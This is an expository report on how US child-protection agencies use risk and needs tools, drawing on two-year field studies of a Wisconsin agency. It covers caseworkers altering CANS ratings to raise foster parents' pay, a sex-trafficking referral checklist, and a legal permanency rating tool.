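# How child-protection caseworkers use several risk tools at once and come to distrust them: the evidence from field studies

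## How a child-protection case is decided, and where scoring tools enter it

Child protection, which Americans usually call child welfare, is the public service that takes reports of suspected child abuse and neglect, investigates some of them, offers help to families and arranges foster care for children who cannot safely stay at home. Each US state runs its own system under its own laws, often through counties or private contractors, while the federal government pays part of the cost and attaches conditions to the money. Caseworkers, who are social workers and similar employees, do most of the daily work. Since the 1990s agencies have also given them tools that turn facts about a family into ratings, a score or a recommendation. These tools are structured forms and, more recently, computer models.

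One case can involve several tools. Researchers who spent two years observing a Wisconsin agency that used four of them reported that staff came to distrust the tools after repeated disappointing experiences, which they called cumulative distrust. The tools enter a case at different points, and the worker who fills in a form is often not the person who acts on the result, so it helps to know who makes each decision when judging that claim.

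### From the hotline call to permanency

Suppose a teacher calls a child-abuse hotline about a seven-year-old boy who comes to school hungry and talks about nights alone at home. A call screener takes down the details and decides whether the agency will investigate. This first decision is called screening. According to the Children's Bureau's federal factsheet *How the Child Welfare System Works* (2020), the agency "screens in" a report when there is enough information to suggest that an investigation is warranted. It "screens out" a report that gives too little information to follow up, or that describes something outside the state's legal definition of abuse or neglect. Agencies received 4.365 million reports in fiscal year 2024 and screened in 47.1 percent of them, according to federal figures quoted in Child Welfare Monitor's blog post *Child Maltreatment 2024*. Some screeners complete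 a checklist before they decide, and in a few counties a computer shows them a risk score.

If the screener lets the report through, an investigator contacts the family within a few hours or days, talks with the parents and perhaps the boy, and may question his teachers or doctor. If staff believe he is in immediate danger, the agency can move him straight away to a relative, a shelter or a foster home. A child's safety today and his risk of later harm are separate questions, and agencies may have a tool for each. In California, San Diego County's *How we investigate child abuse cases* says staff use a family of tools called Structured Decision Making to help answer both questions and to help decide whether to investigate at all.

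An investigation ends with a finding of "substantiated", which typically means that the agency believes maltreatment, as state law defines it, took place, or "unsubstantiated", which means that the evidence is insufficient or the facts do not fit the definition. What happens next also depends on the agency's estimate of the risk of future maltreatment. In the Children's Bureau's outline, the agency may close the case if there is little or no risk, or refer the parents to voluntary services if the risk is low to moderate. If the risk is moderate to high, it may offer services in the home and turn to a court if the parents refuse them. A rating that moves a family into a higher risk band can therefore change what the agency asks of the parents, even without new information about what happened to the child.

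Except in emergencies, a judge decides whether to remove a child from home. Federal funding rules reinforce this, since a state can typically claim federal foster care money for a child only after a judge finds that staying at home is contrary to the child's welfare and that the agency made reasonable efforts to prevent foster care (Congressional Research Service, *Child Welfare*, 2026). The judge also orders visits between child and family and the services that parents must complete, and may appoint a lawyer for the child (Center for Justice Innovation, 2022). Scoring tools enter the court process indirectly, through caseworkers' recommendations. Most families never reach this stage. Of the children who received services after an investigation or similar response in fiscal 2024, an estimated 84 percent received them while living at home.

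Suppose the judge orders foster care for the boy. Agency staff must then find him a placement, the home or institution where he will live. The Congressional Research Service reports that about 331,700 children were in foster care at the end of September 2025, 78 percent of them in foster family homes (including relatives' homes) and 12 percent in group settings. In Wisconsin, this stage has the most tools. In *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha (2023) charted the life of a case with caseworkers there and marked where each tool is used. State employees handle the hotline, with the help of a risk tool, and the investigation. A private non-profit agency then takes over, and its staff use four more tools: a needs assessment called CANS (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths), which also sets the level of foster care and the foster parents' pay; a sex-trafficking checklist;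 a tool for planning services around a child's trauma; and a tool for tracking the case's legal progress. Caseworkers regularly meet with supervisors, consultants and therapists to discuss the case, so one person seldom makes even the everyday decisions alone.

The last stage is permanency, the end of foster care through return to the parents, adoption or legal guardianship. A court must hold a permanency hearing within 12 months of the child's entry into care and every 12 months after that. The plan for most children is to return home, though the agency may prepare a second plan at the same time in case that fails. Under the Adoption and Safe Families Act of 1997, once a child has spent 15 of the last 22 months in foster care, the state must, with some exceptions, move to end the parents' legal rights. Saxena and Guha stress that the court decides on permanency and that the Wisconsin agency's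 staff only make recommendations to the district attorney's office. Nationally, more than 169,900 children left care in fiscal 2025. About 52 percent went back to their parents or informally to a relative, 36 percent went to adoption or guardianship, and 9 percent grew too old for the system.

### Kinds of tool

A structured assessment is a tool whose items a worker rates by hand. The simplest kind has no formula. For example, on the basic CANS form, a worker rates 104 items on a child's needs and strengths. The form's main purpose is to give the professionals around the child a shared picture. Wisconsin applies a formula to the same ratings to determine a level of care and a payment.

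The Structured Decision Making risk tool calculates a family's risk level with a built-in formula. Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) describes the general method as walking employees through a standard set of weighted questions. In an invented example, a worker enters no points for a family with no earlier investigations, one point for one or two, and two points for three or more. The sum over all items gives the risk level. Workers who enter the same answers always get the same level, but their answers may differ, because some items call for an opinion about the parents and a worker who knows the points can see how each answer will affect the total. An April 2024 research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services in Pennsylvania lists further weaknesses: such forms must be short enough to complete quickly, workers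 make mistakes in them, and hardly anyone has checked them against local cases. The county uses a competing kind of tool, but these are fair points about any form.

Its own tool, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), is a predictive risk model, which requires no ratings from the worker. Developers take a large set of past cases (nearly 77,000 reports in Allegheny's first version), find which facts in the administrative records were associated with a later outcome, and use those patterns to compute a score for each new report. Allegheny's score runs from 1 to 20 and reflects the estimated probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. Removal is a decision by officials, so the model predicts what the child-protection system will do, which is related to whether a child is maltreated but is not the same thing.

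The word "algorithm" blurs these differences. Saxena and Guha use it for any computational system that takes in data, processes it and gives an output, which includes all four of the Wisconsin agency's tools. The staff they interviewed knew the same tools as assessments and did not think of the automated parts as separate, although those parts regularly frustrated them. Much of what the Wisconsin research found about "algorithms" is therefore about forms that workers fill in themselves. It is still unclear whether those findings apply to a model that computes its score from records.

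### Why agencies adopted them

Agencies give inconsistent decisions as their first reason for using scoring tools. Before 2016, Allegheny County had no assessment tool for screening. Its screeners had access to a great deal of data on each family, but could not efficiently read and interpret it all while the unit made more than 80 decisions a day. The county reports that different screeners decided differently, and that together they screened in almost half of the lowest-risk reports and screened out one in four of the highest-risk ones. These risk levels appear to be the scoring model's own, calculated afterwards for old reports. If so, the figures measure how far the screeners departed from the model, and other evidence is needed to show that the screeners were wrong.

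High turnover makes consistency harder to achieve. Saxena and Guha report that most case managers at the Wisconsin agency quit within their first two years, and that those who stay handle about 20 cases each. A standard form at least directs newcomers to what an experienced colleague would ask about, but it cannot replace experience. Linda Spears, who heads the Child Welfare League of America, a coalition of agencies, told Route Fifty that a predictive tool can be useful but will not fix everything that leads to poor decisions in a field short of workers.

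Public scandal pushes agencies in the same direction. The press and the public blame them when a child dies at home after someone had reported a concern, and also for the harm done to children they took from their parents. Officials who must answer for either kind of failure have good reason to want a procedure that looks objective and leaves a record.

Funding is also a factor. Saxena and Guha point out that agencies depend on federal and philanthropic grants, and that funders have made more of these available to agencies that invest in "evidence-based" programs. The federal government has also paid for a new generation of case-record systems, the Comprehensive Child Welfare Information System (CCWIS), which link child-protection data with courts, schools and the public health insurer Medicaid. Predictive models rely on linked records like these. Progress on the new systems has been slow,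 according to *CCWIS Implementation Shows Minimal Progress* (2026), a brief from ASPE, the federal health department's planning office.

### Street-level discretion

These reasons all treat the individual worker's judgment as something to be steadied or supplemented. A long tradition in the study of government sees that judgment as part of how policy is made. The political scientist Michael Lipsky coined the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees, such as social workers, police officers and teachers, who deal with people directly and make decisions about them by interpreting policy case by case. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), he argued that policy, as citizens experience it, consists largely of these employees' decisions and the routines they adopt to cope with too many cases and too little time. Discretion is the room they have to use judgment when they apply a rule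 to a case.

Child protection needs a good deal of discretion. The boy in the example may be alone at night because his mother drinks, or because she works a night shift and cannot pay a sitter, and the teacher's report would read the same in either case. Someone has to find out which situation this is and what would help. Nearly three-quarters of maltreatment cases involve some form of neglect, according to the Children's Bureau, and neglect may result from a family's need for financial help. Saxena and Guha add an argument from the computer scientists Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein that a person who meets an unfamiliar case can reconsider the rule while deciding, whereas an algorithm applies the old pattern and can improve only later, from new data.

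Defenders of predictive models answer that discretion also lets in errors and prejudice. "The gut isn't just that good at this," Erin Dalton, the director of Allegheny County's human services department, said in a December 2025 StateScoop article, *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* Dalton's claim is about screening, where a worker on the telephone has minutes to review many records. It is less obviously true of a caseworker who has visited the same family for a year, which is a reason to consider each stage of a case separately when reading the evidence on tools.

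### How common the tools are now

Most US child welfare agencies still rely on hand-rated tools to assess the risk of abuse and neglect, according to *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), a brief from the Administration for Children and Families, the federal agency that oversees child welfare. The agency promotes predictive models in the brief and rates the accuracy of hand-rated tools as minimal, so it had no motive to exaggerate how few agencies have switched. According to Allegheny County's summary, about two-thirds of states used a version of the Structured Decision Making risk tool as of 2024, and most of the others had developed their own checklists.

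Predictive models are much rarer. StateScoop found only "a handful" of state and local agencies using them at the end of 2025. Officials from 21 agencies attended a federal meeting about them that December, and only four of the agencies came from states where counties had such a model (California, Colorado, Oregon and Pennsylvania). Even this short list is uncertain, because Saxena and Guha record that Oregon dropped its tool in June 2022 and that Los Angeles County, which StateScoop also names as a user, had at some point shut a program down. Agencies try these models, abandon them and sometimes start again, so any count soon goes out of date.

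The best-known count comes from the American Civil Liberties Union's *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (2021), which drew on news articles, tool websites, public records and agency reports. It found that agencies in at least 26 states and the District of Columbia had considered predictive tools, and that agencies in at least 11 states were using them. A single county was enough for a state to be counted, so this does not mean that 11 states had adopted a model statewide.

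Idaho planned to start using a risk model in January 2026 and extend it statewide by March, scoring incoming reports and giving supervisors risk scores for open cases. The federal government is also trying to get more states to use predictive tools. In May, the Administration for Children and Families published *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026), and by the fall ten agencies had won federal grants, according to Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026). Indiana will receive $600,000 over three years for a tool to match foster children with suitable homes, which is a different task from screening. Other states have begun to use AI for paperwork. Schwartz, in *Using AI to Improve Child Welfare*, describes systems that answer workers' questions about policy, summarize long case histories and help with documentation,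 and argues that AI is promising for these tasks rather than for automating decisions about a child's safety. Caseworkers would have to use any of these tools in addition to the forms they already complete.

### Ethnographies and audits

One of the two main ways researchers have studied the tools is ethnography, in which an observer spends long periods watching people at work and talking with them. For Saxena and Guha's ethnography, Saxena sat in on 80 team meetings at the Wisconsin agency over two years and then interviewed 20 of its staff about what had happened there. An observer can hear a supervisor complain about a rating and ask why, but sees only one workplace and relies partly on the accounts of the people who agreed to talk.

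An audit is a quantitative check of a tool's inputs, scores, errors or disparities, using recorded data. Allegheny County's summary describes one from California, where Emily Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) compared a predictive model with the hand-rated Structured Decision Making risk tool already in use there. They looked at the 7 percent of children the model scored highest and an equally large group that the existing tool had marked as very high risk. Of the model's group, 74.9 percent were later placed in foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of the other group. The comparison covers far more children than any observer could follow, but it cannot show how workers arrived at the ratings they entered or whether they believed them.

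## A Wisconsin agency observed for two years, and the needs score that set foster parents' pay

The Wisconsin researchers asked how workers arrived at their ratings. Staff said that on CANS, the needs assessment tied to foster parents' pay, caseworkers often chose ratings to produce an acceptable payment. They said this distorted the children's records and the help the children received.

### One study in two papers

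*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) reports on eight months of fieldwork at an agency that served about 900 families and 1,300 children. Saxena observed 55 team meetings between August 2019 and March 2020. Fifteen were 90-minute planning meetings, held in the first 45 days of a case. The other 40 were permanency consultations, hour-long meetings about the obstacles to finding a child a permanent home. After several months of observation, Saxena interviewed 20 staff members for 45 minutes to an hour each, the last three by telephone because of the pandemic. The later paper by Saxena and Guha, which covers two years of fieldwork, draws on 25 planning meetings, 55 consultations and, again, 20 interviews.

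The two papers are best read as one study, so their figures should not be added together. Their tables of interviewees match row for row in sex, job title and years of experience, and some of the same remarks appear in both. Saxena (2023), in *Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector*, places the first study in Milwaukee and describes the two papers as parts of a single dissertation. The 2021 paper goes tool by tool, while the 2023 paper describes the whole agency. When both make the same point about CANS, the second is not independent confirmation of the first.

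Only two of the 20 interviewees were case managers, the caseworkers who visit families and deal with foster parents from week to week. The others were eight supervisors, six permanency staff, two data specialists, a program director and a therapist. Saxena and colleagues explain that case managers leave quickly, and that supervisors and consultants consistently attended the meetings. Interviewing them was a sensible way to reach people who know the agency, and every supervisor had once been a case manager. But most of what the study reports about how caseworkers fill in CANS comes from people who supervise caseworkers or work alongside them. The 2021 paper lists the tools each interviewee used in daily work, and none of the six permanency staff has CANS on their list. The paper counts 18 of the 20 interviewees as frustrated by the tool's inflexibility, so at least four of those 18 were judging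 a tool they did not regularly use.

The researchers interviewed no children, parents or foster parents, as both papers acknowledge. This limit matters a great deal because much of the story concerns what foster parents want and why. Saxena also did not watch the bargaining over pay, which foster parents, case managers and supervisors settle among themselves. The subject came up in 11 of the first 15 planning meetings, but the evidence that workers altered scores comes mainly from what staff said. The interviewer also asked directly about frustration with the "misuse" of the tools, which may have drawn out more stories of misuse than an open question would have. However, the staff were describing conduct that reflects badly on their own agency, which people do not usually invent.

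Some percentages in the 2021 paper don't match their counts. It gives "80%" beside a count of 18 people and "75%" beside a count of 17, but 80 percent of 20 is 16 and 75 percent is 15. The figures below are only those where the percentage and the count agree. They show how many people raised a theme in conversation, not how many agreed with it. An interviewee who didn't mention a theme may have agreed with it, disagreed, or never thought about it.

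### From 30 days of behavior to a monthly payment

According to Saxena and Guha, the psychologist John Lyons originally designed the CANS ratings to record the conclusions a team reached about a child through discussion, not to measure a quantity or predict anything.

State law required the child welfare department to adopt a standard tool that would assess a child's needs, determine the level of care those needs require and guide the choice of placement. According to the Wisconsin Legislature's *Summary of proposed rule*, the department chose CANS and worked with Lyons to customize it. Both papers call what followed a "re-appropriation" of the tool. The term fairly describes how far the tool's use moved from its original purpose, but the change began as official policy, not as a bad habit at the agency.

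The seven-year-old boy from the earlier example now lives with a foster parent. Within 30 days of his arrival, his case manager asks how he has behaved over the past 30 days and rates each item from 0 to 3. The state's current form for children his age is *Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS)*, from the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families (DCF). It is longer than the basic 104-item version, with roughly 150 lines including follow-up questions and sections on the adults in the child's life. The items include sleep, anxiety, school attendance and fire setting, as well as strengths such as optimism and good relations with other children. The case manager enters the ratings in the state's record system and repeats the assessment every six months and whenever the boy moves.

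According to Saxena and Guha, the system then produces three results: the mental health services the child should receive, the level of foster care he needs, from 1 to 5, and a payment to the foster parents. Foster parents at higher levels have more training and certification to care for children with greater needs. Wisconsin DCF's official *CANS Desk Guide* (2023) describes the first two results more modestly. One calculation indicates whether the child should see a mental health professional, and another recommends a placement level but does not prescribe it. Staff experienced the recommendation as more binding than the guide describes. Half of them also said it often made little difference because there were too few suitable homes.

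The payment works by simple arithmetic. Every foster parent gets a basic monthly rate, and the CANS ratings determine a supplement:

supplement = number of qualifying items rated 2 or 3 × a fixed dollar amount

Only certain items qualify. Suppose the fixed amount is $50 (the figures here are invented) and the boy has six qualifying items rated 2 or 3. The supplement is then $300 a month. If the case manager raises two more qualifying items from 1 to 2, it becomes $400. Raising a 2 to a 3 adds nothing. The supplement therefore depends on the choice between 1 and 2, and for many items, such as anxiety, an honest worker could choose either rating.

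The sums are large enough to matter to a household. Wisconsin DCF's *Understanding the Uniform Foster Care Rate* (2026) lists a basic rate of $495 a month for a child aged 5 to 11 and a cap of $2,000 on the total, including supplements and a further "exceptional" payment. At the cap, these additions make up about three-quarters of the total. Foster parents with the lowest certification receive a flat $384 a month with no supplement, so the ratings don't affect their pay.

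### The "rate-setting tool"

Seventeen of the 20 interviewees readily identified CANS as the "rate-setting tool". The state had sensible reasons for tying pay to it. It needed a way to decide which foster parents should be paid more, and a child with serious difficulties takes more time and money to look after. One supervisor defended the principle, saying that foster parents who manage hard behavior and drive a child to therapy should earn more, and that this requires a standard. According to Saxena and Guha, policymakers also expected savings, because good care would reduce a child's needs and the payment would fall with them.

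Twelve of the 20 staff said that a child's first CANS assessment was the most useful, since it gave the team a baseline and helped it avoid placing a troubled child with foster parents who weren't trained to care for one. By the second assessment, however, the foster parents were receiving a payment based on the score and had a reason to keep it from falling.

Foster parents were also usually the main source of information. A good assessment requires talking to teachers, relatives and others who know the child, and one permanency consultant said this could take hours. Case managers did not have the time. Another consultant said case managers spoke only to the foster parents, so the people with a financial stake in the ratings supplied most of the facts behind them.

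The agency's incentives did little to correct this. The two data specialists said that submitting CANS on time counted in caseworkers' annual performance reviews. Fiscal staff chased late forms because these held up payments, but no one in the interviews mentioned anyone checking whether the ratings were right. The supervisor of the permanency consultants said the form meant something different in each office: case managers tried to do a good job on risks and needs, data specialists looked for improvement in the scores, and the fiscal liaison wanted the scores in on time.

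### Who raises the scores, and why

Gaming means entering ratings to get a desired result instead of ratings the worker believes. In the typical account, the caseworker enters the scores, the system generates a payment, the foster parent objects that it is too low, and the caseworker changes the scores until the payment is high enough. A supervisor said that case managers and even supervisors came under pressure to do this. Foster parents can also exaggerate a child's behavior to a caseworker who records it in good faith, which makes the record just as wrong without any gaming by the caseworker. The study cannot show how much the scores were inflated overall or how much of the inflation came from each source.

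Some foster parents had a figure in mind before the assessment began. One supervisor described foster parents who had received $1,500 a month for one child and demanded the same for the next, regardless of that child's needs. Another staff member recalled a foster parent saying, "this is more like a $1600 kid".

Saxena and Guha give three motives for the gaming. The one that staff stressed most was keeping a placement from breaking down. Good foster homes are scarce, and repeated moves make it hard for a child to form lasting relationships. Supervisors had seen foster parents give notice because they could no longer afford to keep a child, and changing a few ratings must have seemed a minor thing to do to prevent that. Another motive was to make up for a basic rate that was too low. In its rate brochure, Wisconsin DCF acknowledges that raising a child costs more than the basic rate provides.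 The last motive was profit. Staff said that certain foster parents took in several children, ran fostering like a business and routinely overstated problems. That may well be true of some, but the accusation comes from the people who negotiated with them, and no foster parent had a chance to answer it.

The shortage of places, and not only money, could lead staff to change scores. If CANS recommended a residential care center and none had an opening, staff altered the ratings to point to a group home or foster home that did, even when it was poorly equipped for the child. Under Wisconsin DCF's desk guide, an agency can instead lawfully place a child below the recommended level if it documents an exception and shows what support the child will get. The guide dates from 2023, after the first round of fieldwork, so staff may have worked under slightly different rules.

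The agency certified every caseworker in CANS, but according to Saxena and colleagues the training did not cover what to do when a foster parent rejects the rate. Ten of the 20 interviewees said that new caseworkers learned this from experienced staff and from practice. Saxena and Guha add that part of the skill was raising the payment without attracting attention, which suggests that staff knew someone higher up might object.

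Eighteen of the 20 acknowledged that caseworkers gamed CANS for higher payments, but eight did not regard the resulting decisions as unethical or unsound. To them, this was how the system worked. The program director said, "I don't think we are gaming the algorithm." The director argued that government policy is full of contradictions, that CANS is policy like any other, and that caseworkers exist to interpret policy and bend it until it works for people. This is how one of Lipsky's street-level bureaucrats might describe the job. Saxena and Guha are sympathetic and call the practice "repair work", meaning extra labor that makes a badly fitting tool serve the case. The term suits a caseworker who raises a score to save a good placement better than it suits one who gives in to a demand for the "standard" $1,500.

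One supervisor thought the gaming was unnecessary because caseworkers could instead ask for an exceptional rate, an openly justified extra payment, to cover things like transportation, therapy and school activities. Few seem to have done so. The request took more time and needed a supervisor's approval, and the supervisor said caseworkers were unlikely to think of it until they were submitting a CANS due the next day. Saxena and colleagues conclude that changing the scores was easier.

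Time may not be the only reason. Wisconsin DCF's *Wisconsin Uniform Foster Care Rates*, a web page for foster parents, describes the exceptional rate as support for children whose needs may be so significant that the other payments will not cover them, and who are at risk of moving to a more restrictive setting. A caseworker could show this for some children, but it would be hard to show for an ordinary child whose foster parents just found the basic rate too low, which was one of the main reasons for the gaming. Foster parents can also ask the agency to reconsider a rate at any time, and can appeal to a formal hearing if they are still unhappy. But they have to describe the child's needs and justify an amount, while a caseworker could get the same result by changing a few ratings.

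### What inflated scores did to children

The ratings that determine the payment also inform decisions about services, so a caseworker who marks a child as depressed to raise the rate also creates a reason to treat the child for depression. Twelve of the 20 interviewees said that children were being referred to services they did not need. A case manager described a child whose foster parents had exaggerated his problems for money, and who ended up telling a therapist that he wasn't sad when asked why he was so sad.

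This wastes money in a system that has little. Saxena and colleagues argue that it also harms children, who are told repeatedly that something is wrong with them, and draws attention away from help for the whole family, which may do more good. These concerns are reasonable, but nobody counted the unnecessary referrals or followed the children who received them. The study shows that experienced staff believed this was happening and could describe cases.

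Even when case managers rate children honestly, the payment rule can penalize foster parents for good care. Suppose the boy's foster mother gets him to therapy every week, sits with him when he has nightmares and persuades him to join a football team. Six months later he sleeps through the night and fights less. His case manager rates his needs lower, and the foster mother's pay falls. The state had regarded such reductions as a saving, but a supervisor saw them as unfair to foster parents. "But then they're punished because the kid's needs go down," the supervisor said, complaining that foster parents who did an exceptional job could receive half as much as others who put in no effort.

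The written rules soften this more than the interviews suggest. Wisconsin DCF's desk guide instructs caseworkers to rate "the child, not the child in services". A need still counts if it is masked by help that must continue for the child to keep functioning well. Under this rule, the boy who sleeps only because someone sits with him should keep his rating, and the payment should fall only when he no longer needs the help. The principle seems right but is difficult to apply. The caseworker has to estimate how the boy would behave without the support he is receiving, and decide whether an attentive foster mother counts as an "intervention" at all. A caseworker who does this honestly may well record a higher rating than the boy's recent behavior seems to justify, and an outsider could easily mistake that for gaming the score.

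### What happened to the records

Changed scores stay on record after the payment is made. The agency's data specialists showed the researchers several cases in which a foster parent's payment had kept rising, though policymakers had expected payments to fall. Taken at face value, such a record means that the child got steadily worse in care, but it might equally mean that the foster parent negotiated well every six months.

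CANS scores can also be too low. Saxena and Guha cite earlier research by Lyons and colleagues, which found that caseworkers were significantly less likely than clinical therapists to detect mental health needs. The therapists were better trained to detect them and were paid to treat whatever they found. For a caseworker, each new need meant more phone calls and appointments to arrange. Caseworkers in Wisconsin had this reason to score low, but they also had a reason to score high when a placement depended on the money. Which reason prevailed probably varied from case to case, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct the data.

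The agency could not easily find out, because it had to enter its case data in the state's central system but could not download the data to study its own practice. Saxena and colleagues report that staff had begun to treat changes in CANS as a measure of progress in a child's mental health, and that these changes influenced decisions about where the child should live. If a caseworker had raised a rating to keep a placement going, that rating could later count as evidence that the child was not doing well there.

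### The conflict with trauma-informed care

Besides their complaints about money, many staff thought CANS conflicted with the trauma-informed care the agency had trained them in. In that approach, staff treat a child's difficult behavior as a possible result of past harm and ask what happened to the child before asking what is wrong. The agency had built its own discussion tool, 7ei, around the same idea. CANS recorded how a child had acted in the last month, and a permanency consultant said there was no way to enter who or what was setting off the behavior.

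Some of these criticisms go too far. The state's form has a section on trauma, where a caseworker can record abuse, neglect, violence at home and how the child is coping with it. One supervisor said that CANS could not record a foster parent's empathy, which is sometimes all that a child needs, but the current form has an item called "Empathy with Child". It also has items on family ties and friendships. However, the form has no way to connect these items. A caseworker can rate a boy high for aggression and high for exposure to family violence, but cannot record that he lashes out when a man raises his voice. Wisconsin DCF acknowledges this limit in its desk guide, which says CANS is about the "what" and not the "why". Not every item counts in every calculation either, so a caseworker may fill in the trauma section carefully and see no effect on the result.

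A permanency consultant described a child with what the consultant called manic depression, which returned every year around the holidays. The child then needed round-the-clock care, and one of the foster parents had to give up a job to provide it. For much of the year the child was fine. If the child was assessed in September, the payment would be based on a month of good behavior, although everyone on the case knew what was coming and what it would cost the family. The consultant said that CANS had no way to account for this. In Saxena and Guha's version of the remark, the consultant added that staff edited the scores in anticipation. The 2021 paper prints a very similar remark by the same person without that admission.

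Here, too, the rules appear to be more flexible than the staff believed. Wisconsin DCF's desk guide calls the 30-day window "arbitrary" and lets caseworkers override it to include earlier events when that is in the child's best interest. Last winter's episode seems to qualify. If the same rule applied at the time of the fieldwork, the consultant's colleagues could have done openly what they were doing quietly, with an explanatory note in the file. The problem would then lie at least as much in the training as in the form. It made little difference to the child whether the rules were strict or staff only believed they were.

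The agency's therapist had a different objection, which other staff had not thought of until the researchers mentioned it. Children who start therapy often behave worse for a while because they are beginning to deal with things they had avoided. In CANS this looks the same as any other decline. Without context, the therapist said, "I just can't interpret whether or not that worsening is actually a bad thing." A team that relied on the score might end a placement or change a treatment just as it was starting to work. When the researchers raised this with a supervisor, she or he added that some severe trauma never shows in behavior, so CANS may be measuring the wrong things.

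The therapist accepted CANS as a structured way to talk about a child before making a decision, but objected when people just entered the numbers, checked whether they had gone up or down since last time, and decided on that basis.

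## The same agency's other three tools

CANS was the only one of the agency's four tools that set anyone's pay, but money was probably not the only problem with it, because staff weren't content with all of the other three. They were fond of one, resented another even though most of them had learned from it, and completed the third mainly because they had to.

### A checklist for sex trafficking

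The Anti Sex-Trafficking tool (AST) is a list of warning signs that staff routinely check for in foster children over ten. It sorts the signs into "At-Risk", "High-Risk" and "Confirmed". According to Saxena and colleagues, a team that finds one or two At-Risk signs and nothing worse keeps the case and continues to monitor the child. The team must refer the child to a specialist unit, the Human Anti-Trafficking Response Team (HART), if it finds three or more At-Risk signs or any High-Risk or Confirmed sign. Every At-Risk sign counts the same, and the team can't lower the count because of anything else it knows about the child.

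The researchers quote only a few of the signs. Wisconsin DCF's *Wisconsin Child Sex Trafficking and Exploitation Indicator and Response Guide* (2017) has the same three headings, the same cut-offs and several of the same signs in nearly the same words. It is very probably the same tool, though the researchers do not say so. It lists ten At-Risk signs, including truancy, gang membership, an older partner, unexplained money or clothes, and a history of physical or sexual abuse. Running away twice in six months is a High-Risk sign.

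One supervisor described a 12-year-old boy with a history of extensive sexual trauma. The team had worked with him for many years and believed it knew why he behaved as he did, but it had to refer him because he met several of the criteria. The supervisor said this "felt very odd". It is not clear from the interview which criteria he met. On the state's list, the abuse already known to everyone would count as one, and truancy and an unexplained new phone would bring the total to the required three.

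The abuse item has a basis, since young people who have been through the child-protection system are at higher risk of trafficking, according to Wisconsin DCF's *Reports of Child Sex Trafficking Allegations & Substantiations to Child Protective Services* (2025). But many children are in foster care because someone abused them, and each of them starts with one sign out of three. The guide seems to have been written for other readers, such as teachers or nurses. It tells them to call child protection or the police, but a foster child already has a caseworker. On its web page *Anti-Human Trafficking Tools & Resources*, the department tells people with concerns about a child to consult the guide, but adds that it is "not intended to be used as a screening tool".

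Going through the list for every foster child over ten is very close to screening. A supervisor made much the same complaint about HART, saying that people used it in settings it was never meant for. It is unclear who was responsible for how AST was used. Saxena and colleagues report that the department itself required AST, partly to collect data on how many young people were at risk, so the agency may have been following instructions that contradicted the guide.

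Staff did value the list, and 14 of the 20 interviewees said it had made caseworkers more alert to trafficking. One supervisor with 19 years in the field recalled that at the start nobody thought about trafficking at all. Another opened the tool whenever a caseworker mentioned a red flag, and they went through it together and discussed what to do, including how to follow up without confronting the young person. The list could have trained staff just as well without the referral rule, if they had been free to decide which children to refer.

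Case managers resented losing the case. A child referred to HART gets a new case manager, which ends a relationship that may have taken years to build. One case manager told the researchers about a teenage girl with a long-term boyfriend. Colleagues looking at the tool had asked, "Is that her boyfriend or her pimp?" The case manager thought the question was absurd because the girl trusted her. She saw that trust as protective in itself.

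She may have been right, but a worker who knows a girl well can also be slow to suspect her boyfriend. One purpose of a fixed rule is to catch cases that such a worker might miss. Fifteen interviewees said that the tool missed context and that a child could show the signs without being trafficked, which is true of any list of warning signs. The study did not follow up the referred children to see what HART found, so it cannot show whether the staff's judgment was better than the rule.

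Twelve interviewees said AST was sending HART more cases than it could handle. Saxena and Guha add that the unit received no extra resources, so the children who most needed its expertise got less of it. Neither paper gives the number of referrals. The state's figures on formal allegations give some idea of how often a suspicion leads to a finding. In 2022, 279 children in Wisconsin were the subject of a trafficking allegation, and investigators substantiated it for 82. In 2023, they substantiated it for 66 of 304. Wisconsin DCF warns that an unsubstantiated allegation may still be true, because investigators must interview the alleged trafficker before they can substantiate it, and sometimes that interview is impossible. It also believes many cases go unreported.

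Trafficking is so harmful that a state might reasonably accept several needless referrals for every trafficked child it finds. Since May 2017, Wisconsin law has also required agencies to screen in every report of suspected child trafficking, even when the suspect is not a parent. But a low threshold only protects children if the people who receive the referrals have time to look into them, and the state did not fund that time when it set the threshold.

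### A rating that changes with a court date

Federal law sets a deadline for ending the rights of parents whose children are in foster care, and the Legal Permanency Status tool (LPS) is one of the ways Wisconsin tracks it. The deadline arrives when a child has spent 15 of the last 22 months in care, so going home for a while does not reset the count. If a girl spends nine months in foster care, four months back with her mother and then six more in care, she has reached 15 months within a period of 19. Her mother has to complete any services the judge ordered before then. Toward the end of the period, the team must start looking for another permanent home, even if this upsets the parents. Saxena and Guha note that many people have criticized the law for ending parents' rights so fast.

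According to Wisconsin DCF, after a federal review in April 2010 the state promised in an improvement plan to get children to permanency sooner, especially those who had been in care for a long time. The plan included developing the state's permanency consultations further. At the Milwaukee-area agency, these meetings take place about 5, 10 and 15 months into a case and continue until it closes. A permanency consultant leads the team through LPS, which requires a rating of "Good", "Fair" or "Poor" and a record of the obstacles to permanency.

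Thirteen of the 20 interviewees found the ratings ambiguous, even though the state defines them. According to Wisconsin DCF's *Legal Permanency Definitions*, a child's status can be "Fair" if the child lives with a family in a setting that the child, caregivers and caseworkers "believe could endure lifelong", a plan for safety and stability is in place, everyone is committed to it, and any legal issues "are being addressed". Two consultants could agree on every fact about a foster family and still disagree on whether the arrangement might last a lifetime, because one was more hopeful than the other. Staff told the researchers that this happened and that the rating depended on the team.

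One permanency consultant with 20 years' experience complained that a placement's rating would suddenly change to "Good" when the court set a date. "We now have a 'Good' rating because we have a court hearing," the consultant said, although ending the parents' rights or arranging a guardianship might take three more years. The placement could be rated "Good" for all that time, and the child could still end up without a permanent home.

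Part of the confusion may come from differing descriptions of what LPS rates. Staff and the researchers both described it as a rating of the placement, while the state's definitions refer to "permanency status". A child can live in an excellent foster home while their legal future remains unsettled. If the tool measures legal progress, a court date is relevant because it shows that the case is moving. But it is poor evidence of how soon the case will end, and a manager who added up the "Good" ratings across the agency could easily conclude that children were closer to permanency than they were.

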